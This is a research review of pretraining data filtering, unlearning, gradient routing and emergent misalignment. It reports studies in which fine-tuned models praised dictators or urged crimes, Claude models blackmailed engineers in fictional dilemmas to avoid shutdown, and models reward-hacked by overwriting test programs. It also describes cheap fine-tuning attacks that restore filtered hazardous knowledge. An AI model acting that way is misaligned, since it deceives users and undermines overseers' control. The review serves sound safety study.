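Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further, so EleutherAI fine-tuned its filtered models on the kind of text it had removed from their training data. The models showed substantial resistance to this fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, whereas attackers can usually undo post-training safeguards within a few hundred steps.

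One of those safeguards is circuit breaking, which trains a model so that its internal activity on harmful text points in a very different direction from before. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working when EleutherAI fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The same fine-tuning did not teach the filtered model any of the knowledge that filtering had kept out.

The attack still used less than 0.06% as many tokens as the original training run. EleutherAI acknowledges that an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. It thinks suitable text would be harder to get than computing power, since the harmless stand-in dataset and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make.

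Filtering failed when the prompt supplied the missing knowledge. EleutherAI wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models each question with its abstract. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered one answered well. Circuit breaking prevented this, and combining it with filtering gave better protection overall than either method alone. No combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstracts.

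EleutherAI also tried to strengthen the filter by teaching the models false biology. It rewrote the dangerous documents to include errors and mixed them into the last part of training. This often raised the filtered models' scores, possibly because the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

None of these experiments shows whether a model that never learned dangerous knowledge can learn to refuse requests for it. EleutherAI tested its models on exam-style questions and did not train them to be assistants.

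### Filtering single tokens

Both teams removed whole documents. This discards a lot of harmless text when a long article is removed for one dangerous paragraph, and it keeps the dangerous paragraph when the article as a whole looks harmless. Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, too few to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge as a stand-in while keeping related subjects such as biology.

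They tried two methods. Loss masking leaves medical words in the text but gives the model no practice at predicting them. It changes the quantity that training lowers to

L = −Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where mₜ is 0 if a classifier has labelled the token xₜ as medical, and 1 otherwise. In the sentence "The nurse inserted the catheter and went to lunch", the model wouldn't learn to predict "inserted the catheter", but it would read those words before predicting "went to lunch". Token removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never reads it. This hides the subject more thoroughly but leaves gaps in the text.

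Rathi and Radford compared the methods by calculating how much training compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as poorly as each filtered model did. For their largest model, filtering documents was equivalent to cutting compute 30-fold, and removing tokens was equivalent to cutting it more than 7,000-fold. The second figure is less certain because the models they trained spanned only about a 100-fold range of compute, so it seems to depend on extending the trend below the smallest model.

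The filtered models also scored close to chance on two medical exams. Token filtering made their free-form answers to health questions at least ten times less likely to be correct. Some answers were fluent but false, which is one reason a developer would want such a model to refuse. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores and left scores in other subjects unchanged.

Filtering became more effective as the models grew. But when Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold could make up for a poor classifier, but it somewhat reduced general performance.

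### Teaching an ignorant model to refuse

Rathi and Radford ran their refusal test on 1.8-billion-parameter models that had already learned to chat. They trained each model to give a one-sentence refusal to common health questions and a normal reply to other requests. They tested the models on new questions of both kinds and repeated the training with three random seeds.

The model trained with token removal refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. The model trained with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. Document filtering had the worst result, because the model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

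Their explanation is that the model learns to distinguish tokens it has trained on from tokens it hasn't. The loss-masked model fits this explanation because it had read medical words as context, so they were less strange to it. Document filtering may have blurred the distinction because the documents it kept still contained medical words, but the experiment did not test this.

The researchers also fitted probes to distinguish medical from non-medical tokens using the models' internal activity. The probes worked almost as well on the filtered models as on the unfiltered one, and the gap was smaller in larger models.

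The probes did worse at distinguishing two medical subjects, neurology and infectious disease. A filtered model can apparently detect that a subject is unfamiliar but has little ability to identify which subject it is. If a developer removed all of virology from the training data, the model could learn to refuse virology questions in general. It might not be able to refuse only the dangerous ones and answer "I don't know" when a student asks how a vaccine works.

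A model that refuses whatever is unfamiliar might also refuse a harmless question about an obscure craft. It might still answer a dangerous request phrased in everyday words, though its lack of knowledge would limit the harm.

These results count against Wu's prediction that a model needs to learn about a subject before a developer can teach it how to respond. But the test measured how well a modest amount of refusal training generalizes to new questions. A company would use much more refusal training, and the unfiltered model might then do as well as the filtered one. Real dangerous requests also tend to be closer to legitimate science than health questions are to everyday requests. Rathi and Radford also did not test jailbreaks.

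### Restoring the ability for about 80 dollars

Refusal training offers little protection once a model's weights are public, because users can train the refusals away. The developer then has to rely on the model's ignorance of dangerous material. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners, measured how much it takes to undo that ignorance.

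Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words. Developers usually release their weights, and some already exclude viral data for safety. Maiwald and colleagues trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some on all the data and some on data without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at filling in hidden parts of viral proteins but hardly affected how well they did on other proteins. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size, because the unfiltered models improved faster on viral proteins.

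The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the sequences it had removed. The largest model caught up with its unfiltered counterpart after 12 to 20 hours on a single high-end chip, which cost $47 to $79 and took less than half a percent of the computing power used to pretrain it. Smaller models cost even less to restore, so filtering might be a real obstacle in much larger ones.

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that an attacker could also undo EleutherAI's filtering for less than $100, if the right text were available. The two teams therefore largely agree that access to data is a bigger obstacle than the cost of computing power. Most of the relevant protein sequences are public, but a dataset of truly dangerous instructions would be much harder to assemble, so filtering is more promising for language models than the protein result alone suggests.

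The protein models also learned little about one family of viruses from data on the others, so controlling who can obtain the most sensitive data might work. However, fine-tuning on permitted, non-viral data restored part of the filtered model's ability to predict the effects of mutations. The AI company Scale, which worked with several research groups on open biology models, likewise reports that harmful knowledge may persist in a model's hidden layers after filtering.

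All these tests measured skill at prediction. The researchers had no way to determine how much a change in that skill would change real biological risk.

### A separate classifier

A developer can use a separate classifier to recognise harm, checking requests before they reach the main model and answers before they reach the user. The main model then doesn't have to recognise harm itself, though the argument for exposure assumes it must. The classifier learns from harmful examples, but it outputs only a verdict, so a user can't trick it into explaining what it has learned.

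Siddiqui and colleagues describe such classifiers as a standard part of commercial systems in *Position*, a paper arguing that limits on a model's capabilities should be a separate goal from alignment. Data filtering already divides the work between models in a similar way. Chen and colleagues trained a small model on labelled examples of harmful text, then used it to filter a larger model's training data.

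A classifier may not need much specialist training text either. Rathi and Radford pretrained theirs on a corpus that was half medical papers, instead of on general educational web pages. Its score for accuracy and completeness, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.830 to 0.834 on one set of documents and fell from 0.880 to 0.877 on another. The web pages already contained some medical text, so this doesn't show that a classifier would work without any.

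Classifiers make mistakes, and Rathi and Radford note that attackers can easily find jailbreaks for them. Anyone who downloads a model can also run it without the classifier. In both cases, a main model that never learned the dangerous material limits the damage. The classifier can catch some of what filtering the training data can't prevent, such as a user pasting dangerous text into the prompt.

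### Knowledge in a removable part of the network

Filtering works only as well as the labels on the training data. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) that when EleutherAI's biology classifier was set to catch 98% of hazardous documents, more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. A developer must either throw away a lot of harmless text or let some dangerous text through. Gradient routing partly avoids this choice by confining what the model learns from dangerous text to a part of the network that the developer can later delete.

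In ordinary training, each piece of text produces a gradient, a list of adjustments to the model's internal numbers that would make the text more probable. Gradient routing multiplies parts of the gradient by weights that depend on the text. A weight of 1 lets an adjustment through and 0 blocks it, so the developer can choose which part of the network learns from which text.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the method and found that it also affected text they had not labelled. In one experiment, they confined what a model learned from predicting the word "California" to a single dimension of its activity across most of its layers. After training, the words most closely tied to that dimension also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". Once part of a network specialises in a subject, related text tends to train that part too, an effect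 they called absorption. In their test with children's stories, routing removed a theme better than filtering did when some stories lacked labels.

Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version. They divide the model's internal numbers into a large group, θ_retain, and a small group, θ_forget, and treat each text according to its label:

1. If the text is about the unwanted subject, training sets the adjustments to θ_retain to zero, so only θ_forget learns from it.
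2. If the text is clearly about something else, θ_forget is set to zero while the model makes its predictions. The model thereby learns to work without that group.
3. If the label is uncertain, both groups learn normally.
4. After training, the developer permanently sets θ_forget to zero.

They tested this by removing Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories. When a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, was unlabeled, the finished model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, so less than 1% of the information had leaked into the rest of the network. The leak was smaller in larger models, though the largest had only 64 million parameters.

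Shilov and colleagues also removed knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. At any given level of general knowledge, it had less knowledge of biology than models trained on filtered data. Restoring this knowledge took 92 million tokens of biology text, roughly two thirds as much as the original corpus contained. A strictly filtered model needed the same amount, while a model whose biology knowledge the team had tried to erase after training needed only 13 million. Routing made training about 5 to 6% less efficient.

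A developer can also keep the removable part for trusted users. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave a model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Each layer of the network computes

h_out = Σ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in),

where E₁ is the main module, which is always on, and each other Eᵢ is a specialist module that the developer switches on or off by setting mᵢ to 1 or 0. A vaccine laboratory could use the model with the virology module on, while the public used it with the module off. Producing the five versions they compared by filtering would take five training runs, and this method needed one. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, the results closely matched those of filtering.

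The modules worked better than filtering when half the training data had no labels. On the subjects it was not supposed to know, a model with its modules off performed like an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while a filtered model performed like one 85% of the way through. The model with its modules off was still far from completely ignorant of those subjects, although part of its performance came from general skill with language.

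Roland and colleagues do not know whether later training, such as instruction tuning or preference training, would strengthen or weaken the separation. Their experiments also didn't test refusal, so they don't show whether a model can learn to decline questions about a module that the developer has switched off. Rathi and Radford's explanation gives some reason to doubt that it can. If refusal depends on the tokens being unfamiliar, it may be weaker when the main part of the network has read those tokens during training, as it did under loss masking.

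### Looking it up or working it out

A capable model may not need to remember dangerous knowledge if it can find it online or work it out. *On excluding dangerous information from training*, a forum post, acknowledged this but proposed leaving hacking and biological threats out of training data in the hope of delaying the danger. It predicted that both abilities would arrive later than other serious risks. Assistants that search the web are now common, so filtering can no longer do much to delay models finding this knowledge online.

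EleutherAI replies that if a model can find dangerous information with a search tool, a person could use the same tool without the model. This argument is reasonable for a single fact but less convincing when a model also explains difficult papers, combines them and corrects the user's mistakes. EleutherAI's own test doesn't settle the matter, because the group chose questions that a non-expert could easily answer after reading the abstract.

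A company that runs the model on its own servers can also give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive material, as EleutherAI suggests. The model's ability to use information in its prompt then becomes an advantage, because the company can supply knowledge to a trusted biologist without building it into every copy of the model.

It is harder to prevent a model from working out the missing knowledge. Siddiqui and colleagues warn that a large model might rebuild a dangerous ability by combining harmless facts. The protein models failed to learn about one viral family from others, which is some evidence against this, but those models were small and could not reason in words. Rathi and Radford think filtering might become less effective beyond a certain model size, if very capable models can learn a subject from the few examples that a filter misses. In the experiments with reported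 model sizes, the largest model had 6.9 billion parameters, which is too small to rule this out.

Siddiqui and colleagues answer that filtering can be worthwhile without being perfect, because most attackers have limited money and skill, and making misuse harder or more expensive will stop many of them. Rathi and Radford add that a model trained on filtered data would have to reason at length to reconstruct the missing knowledge. A classifier that reads the reasoning trace would then have much more evidence of what the user wants than a short, memorised answer would provide. This helps only when the developer can see the trace and the trace reflects the model's real reasoning.

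A developer could make reconstruction harder by filtering more broadly, but that would remove more useful knowledge. In Shilov and colleagues' experiment, a strict filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science left the model knowing less biology, but it disproportionately damaged the model's knowledge of those neighbouring subjects. A commenter on the forum post similarly argued that a model with no knowledge of security would write insecure code. The author replied that programmers need to know about common mistakes and how to avoid them, but not most techniques for exploiting them. A filter could make that distinction, but a model that understands the mistakes already has part of what it needs to work out the attacks.

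## When a model takes on what it is shown

A model trained on thousands of scam emails probably learns to recognise and write scams. It may also become more likely to deceive people. This second kind of change, in which a model becomes more inclined to do what it was shown in training, is called adoption.

The main argument against training models on harmful content is that they may adopt it. Some adoption is unsurprising, as when Li and colleagues' models became more toxic after training on 4chan posts. Developers have more reason to worry when adoption spreads beyond what the model was shown. A model may pick up a generally bad character from narrow examples, or start doing things that its training text only described.

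### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. When they then asked the model about unrelated subjects, it sometimes praised dictators, recommended crimes or argued for enslaving humans. They called this emergent misalignment, meaning bad behaviour across many subjects that appears after training on one narrow kind of bad example.

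Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect. In another control, the team kept the flawed code but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for a security course. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the broad misalignment largely disappeared. Since the code was nearly identical, the flaws alone can't explain the misalignment. The assistant's apparent intent differed, since it was either sabotaging a user who trusted it or helping a teacher.

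A second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. The rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight questions the team had picked because they showed interesting behaviour, and 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. The 6% figure is probably the better estimate.

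Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it beyond code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. Incorrect answers in any field made the model broadly misaligned, while correct ones did not. One model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank or starting a Ponzi scheme to a user who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, so removing only the obvious errors would leave the more harmful kind in the data.

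The team also used reinforcement learning, with a grader that rewarded reasoning models for wrong answers. The grader gave only a score and no text to imitate, but the models still became broadly misaligned. Some took on a "bad boy" persona in their reasoning traces.

### Characters learned in pretraining

Wang and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning was strengthening something already in the model. To find it, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They looked for features that became more active after the harmful fine-tuning, then steered the model by adjusting each one. Adjusting any of ten features could make the original GPT-4o misaligned and make the misaligned versions behave better. The most powerful, which they named "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model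 they examined.

Nadaf found a similar structure in an open model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model identical answers after two instructions, one presenting the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. The differences in the model's activity gave a small set of directions that represent what kind of person is speaking. While fine-tuning the model on examples that were bad in one narrow way, Nadaf removed these directions by replacing each activity vector h with h − UUᵀh, where the columns of U are the directions. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, and removing random directions instead made no difference. When Nadaf added the directions to the original model, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned.

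This is good evidence that the directions help cause the misbehaviour, though removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026) likewise found that a model's activity before narrow fine-tuning predicts how aligned its answers will be afterwards.

The security-course control did not reduce misalignment in Nadaf's model. After fine-tuning on insecure code, 1.8–5.2% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5–8.0% when the training requests gave an educational reason for the code. Nadaf detected the expected difference only in the first training step, when insecure code without that reason pushed the model slightly more towards misaligned answers. A legitimate reason may therefore not protect every model as it did GPT-4o.

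If the bad character comes from pretraining, some web pages must have taught it. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web pages for those that most strongly activated the relevant features in four open models. Many of these pages were about villains, domination and manipulation. But fine-tuning on these human-written pages did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, even when the team presented each page as the answer to a suitable question. The models often became incoherent instead.

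The team then had a language model write new questions and answers inspired by the same pages. Fine-tuning on these made up to 10.4% of one model's answers misaligned, compared with 4.0% when the questions and answers were inspired by random pages. Training on the pages about villains themselves caused much less misalignment. Vetter and colleagues could not tell whether the question-and-answer format or the style of AI-written text caused the difference. They suggest that pretraining forms the character and fine-tuning attaches it to the assistant.

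### Stories about AI in pretraining

Text that portrays AI as deceitful might lead a model to deceive people when it acts as an AI system itself. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

Anthropic has used this idea to explain its own models' behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes models that sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional dilemmas to avoid being shut down. Anthropic believes this behaviour came originally from internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, according to a company statement quoted in *Anthropic Says Claude Turned Evil for a Bizarre Reason* (Vermes, 2026). In a further explanation, quoted in *Better Bedtime Stories for AI* (Finn, 2026), Anthropic said that in situations post-training had not covered, Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as pretraining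 had taught it to expect an AI to act.

*Alignment Pretraining* tested the idea by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. The models differed mainly in the text about AI they were trained on. For one model, the researchers used a list of blocked terms to remove general discussion of AI and hostile portrayals of intelligent machines, such as HAL 9000. The list flagged 9.3% of the main pretraining data, which the researchers replaced with other documents from the corpus.

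Other models were trained on the unfiltered corpus plus synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and science fiction, which made up about 1% of their training text. In one set of these documents, AI systems chose a harmful action in a high-stakes situation, and in the other they chose the safe one.

The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the 2,671 scenarios based on articles and similar sources. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503, which were based on textbooks.

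The researchers then gave every model the same post-training, which included more than two million example conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option. The figures after post-training come from tests in which the prompt told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Text about AI | Articles, before post-training | Textbooks, before | Articles, after post-training | Textbooks, after |
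|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% | 31.3% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% | 23.1% |
| Misaligned AI added throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% | 14.5% |
| Misaligned AI added at the end | 73.5% | 67.9% | 42.6% | 38.1% |
| Aligned AI added throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% | 7.1% |
| Aligned AI added at the end | 0.9% | 0.6% | 9.4% | 8.7% |
| Filtered, aligned AI added throughout | 4.2% | 4.0% | 7.3% | 5.9% |

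Before post-training, documents about misaligned AI raised the rate at which the model chose the misaligned option from 45% to 51% on the article questions and barely changed it on the textbook questions. Since guessing would score 50%, neither rate shows much of a preference for misbehaviour. When the researchers put 500 million tokens of such documents into the last billion tokens of training, the model chose the misaligned option 73.5% of the time, which is stronger evidence of adoption.

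Post-training narrowed the differences but didn't remove them. The model that had read about aligned AI throughout pretraining still chose the misaligned option only 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Surprisingly, the model that had read about misaligned AI throughout pretraining also did better than the unfiltered model, at 21%. A model that had read about misaligned AI only at the end of pretraining remained worse than the unfiltered one.

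### Why good examples beat filtering

Filtering cut the misalignment rate from 45% to 31%, while adding good examples cut it to 9%. *Alignment Pretraining* suggests that filtering removed many bad expectations without replacing them, because it left the model with almost no training text about how an AI behaves when the stakes are high. The filtered model's answers on a personality test were also closer to random than the unfiltered model's, as if it had learned little about what an AI system is like.

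The good examples also contained a lot about harm. In many of them, the AI considers a misaligned action, explains what is wrong with it and chooses the aligned one. A model could learn from such a document what the temptation looks like and how an AI should respond to it.

But the comparison favours the added documents, because the researchers wrote them to match the test. Each article question had about 2,800 documents on similar situations. The textbook questions show that the model hadn't just memorised answers, but one language model wrote both sets of questions, in the same format and about similar risks. Stories about kind and loyal AI companions were less closely related to the test and worked much less well. The researchers suspect that too much of the text in fiction is plot and scenery.

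Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found similar limits in larger models. They used midtraining, a late part of pretraining, to teach models a fictional charter for choosing which ships to send on trade routes, then fine-tuned the models to follow five of its seven rules. In GLM-4.5-Air, which has roughly 110 billion parameters, midtraining on the charter raised obedience to the other two rules from 19% to 53%. The gain shrank when they replaced examples of those two rules in action with descriptions of the rules. Good examples seem to work best when they show the desired behaviour in situations like those the model will meet.

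Developers can also combine filtering with adding good examples. Before post-training, the combination gave a rate of 4.2%, compared with 9.2% for the good examples alone. After post-training, the gap was only two percentage points, so filtering added little. The good examples lowered average performance on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

### Learning to cheat from descriptions

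A related experiment at Anthropic in 2025 tested whether descriptions of bad behaviour are enough to make a model adopt it. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues continued the pretraining of several models on synthetic documents about reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the task's purpose. One set of documents described a fictional world in which Claude often does this, and the other described a world in which Claude never does. Both sets discussed reward hacking at length without demonstrating it.

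In the largest model, the documents about a cheating Claude raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, and the documents about an honest Claude lowered it to 3.5%. Anthropic's Haiku model showed the same pattern, but the second-largest model didn't cheat more after reading about cheating. More blatant cheating remained very rare. When the models could overwrite the program that tested their code, Haiku tried to do so in 0.09% of cases after reading about a cheating Claude, compared with 0.02% without the documents.

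The documents affected reasoning more than behaviour. In the largest model, reasoning about how to maximise reward rose from 0.5% of responses to 7.3% after training on the documents about cheating. It also rose to 2.2% after training on the documents about honesty, even though cheating fell. Some of the documents about honesty contained the argument that doing what the user wants is the best way to earn reward, so the model may have learned to reason about reward along with the good behaviour.

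Realistic post-training removed the increase in test overwriting and almost all of the increase in deception. Smaller effects remained under some methods, including a greater tendency to match political answers to the user's views. In a further test, the team first trained models to be helpful, which left very little reasoning about reward, and then rewarded them for cheating. The models trained on documents about a cheating Claude returned to reasoning about reward much more than the others did, so post-training had hidden the documents' effect without fully undoing it.

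### What a filter for harmful actions misses

Developers increasingly train agents (models that act through tools) on records of other models at work. If an agent misbehaves in a record, the obvious remedy is to delete the harmful steps. Dixit (2026) tested this with Llama 3.3 70B in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*. The training data was about 1,000 synthetic records of an agent calling tools. In some steps the agent did something harmful, such as slowing down another program so its own would run faster.

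Dixit then tested whether the model would leak confidential information in a fictional workplace. The original model leaked it in 4.6% of runs. The rate was 24.9% after training on the harmful records and 24.6% after training on the same records without the harmful steps. Training on records that were harmless from the start raised the rate to 15.5%, and training on an ordinary public dataset of tool use raised it to 7.3%.

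Dixit concludes that the model that wrote the harmful records left traces of its bad intent throughout them. The pattern of the remaining steps could carry such traces, but the study did not identify them. Much of the increase came from something other than bad intent, since training on harmless records also tripled the rate. Dixit tested only one model with a single prompt, run 1,000 times, and the trained models showed no misbehaviour in separate tests of scheming. The result is a reason to distrust filters that delete only the visibly harmful steps, but the size of the effect could be very different with other models or prompts.

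A developer might instead look for the examples that do the most damage. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues at EleutherAI estimated how much each of 5,900 pieces of bad advice contributed to emergent misalignment. They based their estimate on the formula

influence of example m = −∇φ · H⁻¹∇ℓₘ.

Here φ measures how misaligned the model's answers are, and ∇φ is the direction of change in the model's parameters that would increase φ fastest. ℓₘ is the model's loss on example m, which training reduces. H⁻¹ corrects for how sharply the total loss curves in different directions. An example has high influence if learning it also moves the model towards misaligned answers.

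To check the estimates, the team removed some of the examples and trained the model again. When the model was trained on all the bad career advice, about 45% of its answers to the test questions were misaligned. Removing a random fifth of the examples made almost no difference. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40%, while removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. A safety classifier had labelled all the examples as harmful, but its scores were a poorer guide than the estimates to which examples mattered.

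This complicates filtering by how harmful a text looks. Deleting a poorly chosen fifth of the bad advice left the model worse than deleting none of it. The most influential examples also differed between models, so a list made for one model would only partly suit another. Training on a random 5% of the examples caused about as much misalignment as training on the whole set, so a filter would have to catch nearly all of them.

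### Where the toxicity results conflict

Li and colleagues' 4chan experiment and the research on misaligned-AI text both found that models took on what they were shown. Before any treatment, the models trained on 4chan data were more toxic than the clean ones, just as the models shown text about misaligned AI at the end of training made worse choices. The two lines of research disagree about what happens after post-training, when Li and colleagues' exposed models ended up less toxic.

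*Alignment Pretraining* partly supports Li and colleagues on this. On the article questions, post-training cut the misalignment rate by 30 percentage points in the model trained throughout on text about misaligned AI, 11 points in the unfiltered model and only 3 points in the filtered one. Models with more exposure improved more, as the argument for exposure predicts.

The results conflict on whether that improvement justifies leaving harmful text in. Li and colleagues' exposed model overtook the clean one after treatment, but the unfiltered model in *Alignment Pretraining* still did worse than the filtered one, at 34% against 28%. The model trained on text about misaligned AI only at the end did worse still. Timing may explain part of this, since Li and colleagues mixed in 4chan text throughout training. The treatments also differed. Li and colleagues targeted toxicity directly, while the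 safety examples in *Alignment Pretraining* mostly covered toxicity and misuse, even though the test measured deception and power-seeking. Better-matched post-training might have let the unfiltered model catch up.

The emergent misalignment studies and the toxicity experiments are compatible because they changed different stages of training. Betley and colleagues trained a finished assistant to give harmful answers as its own, while Li and colleagues trained a model on strangers' posts before it became an assistant. A model can learn from such posts how abusive people talk without learning that an assistant should talk that way. The results of Vetter and colleagues fit this distinction, though their human-written pages made the models too incoherent for a clean test.

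The studies also measure different things. Toxicity scores measure the wording of a text, while misalignment tests mostly measure the choices or advice in it. A politely worded plan to deceive a user would get a low toxicity score but do badly on an alignment test. Li and colleagues also measured recognition, which *Alignment Pretraining* did not. The filtered model in *Alignment Pretraining* may therefore have made better choices while being worse at spotting misbehaviour by other AI systems.

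### Doubts about the evidence

Some sceptics question the measurements. *Position* (2026), by Gupta, Nutter and colleagues at ETH Zurich, calls for stronger evidence in misalignment research. They scored the same set of answers in several ways, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge and on whether scores exactly at the threshold counted. They also fine-tuned a model on harmless but unusual tastes in art and got a rate of 5.9%, so a small effect may come from odd training data in general. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that models can be misaligned in different ways, so even equal rates may not mean the same thing.

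Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, question how common the effect is. They confirmed it in GPT-4o, but among 12 open models fine-tuned on insecure code, only two showed it consistently. It usually appeared late in fine-tuning, after the model had mostly learned the task. Stopping early avoided it and kept an average of 93% of what the model had learned. But this only helps a developer who knows the data might be harmful and tests for the damage.

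*Alignment Pretraining* has two weaknesses: it used small models, and it trained only one on each version of the data. Results from small models could understate the danger, since both of the models that Schreiber and Goldstein found consistently vulnerable had more than 200 billion parameters. Bad advice seems to be more potent than insecure code, since Vetter and colleagues and Paulo and colleagues used it to misalign models with 27 billion parameters or fewer.

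The multiple-choice format is a more serious problem. Choosing the better of two written options is much easier than noticing a temptation during a long task, and a model may say one thing and do another. In one of Baines and colleagues' experiments, a model midtrained to put the charter before profit did so 90% of the time. After the team changed 2% of the fine-tuning examples to favour profit, the rate fell to 13%, but the model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before.

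That experiment also supports the objection that later training can override what a model adopted earlier. Wang and colleagues found that this applies to bad behaviour too. About 200 harmless examples were enough to restore a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. But later training may not correct the behaviour in every setting. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that in an Anthropic study, a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks behaved well in conversation after standard post-training but remained misaligned when writing code.

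## Presenting harmful text as wrong

Developers can also keep harmful text in training and mark it as wrong, hoping that the model will learn what abuse or deceit looks like without imitating it. Suppose a web forum contains the sentence "People from that village are vermin." The developer could label the sentence by putting a tag that means "bad" in front of it and training the model on both. The developer could instead add commentary, such as a history lesson on how propagandists have called people vermin to excuse attacks on them. A third option is to use the insult in a rejected answer. The developer would write two replies to a request for a joke about the villagers, one containing the insult and one declining, and train the model to prefer the second.

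All three methods rely on context changing what a model learns from the same words. The experiments on insecure code suggest that it sometimes does, since giving an educational reason for the flawed code largely protected GPT-4o but not the open model that Nadaf tested.

### Good and bad tags

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested a form of labelling called conditional training. It has four steps:

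1. A classifier scores every sentence in the corpus, for example for toxicity.
2. The developer puts a "good" tag before each sentence that passes a chosen threshold and a "bad" tag before each one that fails.
3. The model trains on the whole tagged corpus in the usual way.
4. In use, the developer starts the model's text with the "good" tag.

Ordinary pretraining teaches a model the overall probability of each sentence x, which is a mixture of two parts:

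p(x) = p(good) · p(x | good) + p(bad) · p(x | bad).

A model trained in the ordinary way draws on both good and bad text when it writes. In conditional training, a classifier tags each training sentence as "good" or "bad", and the model learns to tell the two apart. When its output starts with the "good" tag, the model samples only from p(x | good), the distribution of text tagged "good". Some toxic text can still get through, because the classifier will have tagged some toxic sentences as "good".

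Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. They sampled 4,096 texts from each model and used the toxicity classifier they had used for the tags to estimate the probability that each text was toxic. The average estimate fell from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011 with tags. This test can't detect any toxicity that the classifier misses.

The team also tried to stop models from revealing personal information and from breaking the style rules of the Python programming language. Filtering produced the fewest style violations and came second to conditional training on the other two tasks. But it reduced general ability more than any other method on two of the three tasks, while the tagged models for toxicity and personal information were slightly better than ordinary ones at predicting the last word of a passage.

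Tags worked better when the model saw them from the start. A model pretrained normally on the first half of the data and with tags on the second half scored 0.0018 for revealing personal information, compared with 0.0013 for a model with tags throughout. The tagged models also resisted hostile prompts better than ordinary models did. However, when another language model spent ten rounds searching for prompts that would provoke them, their scores were still rising at the end.

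These models were tiny by current standards. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open problems, noted that little research had examined how such methods scale with model size or handle more complex preferences.

### Labels in plain language

*Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues, 2023), from the chip company NVIDIA, tested two similar methods on larger models. The researchers split their corpus into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each for toxicity with Perspective. One method, MEDA, adds a number, such as "toxicity: 0.1", to the start of a sample. The other, INST, adds a sentence such as "This is a non-toxic post." INST labelled 90% of the samples that scored at least 0.5 and 90% of those that scored below 0.1. About 65% of the corpus had no label, so the models also learned from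 ordinary text.

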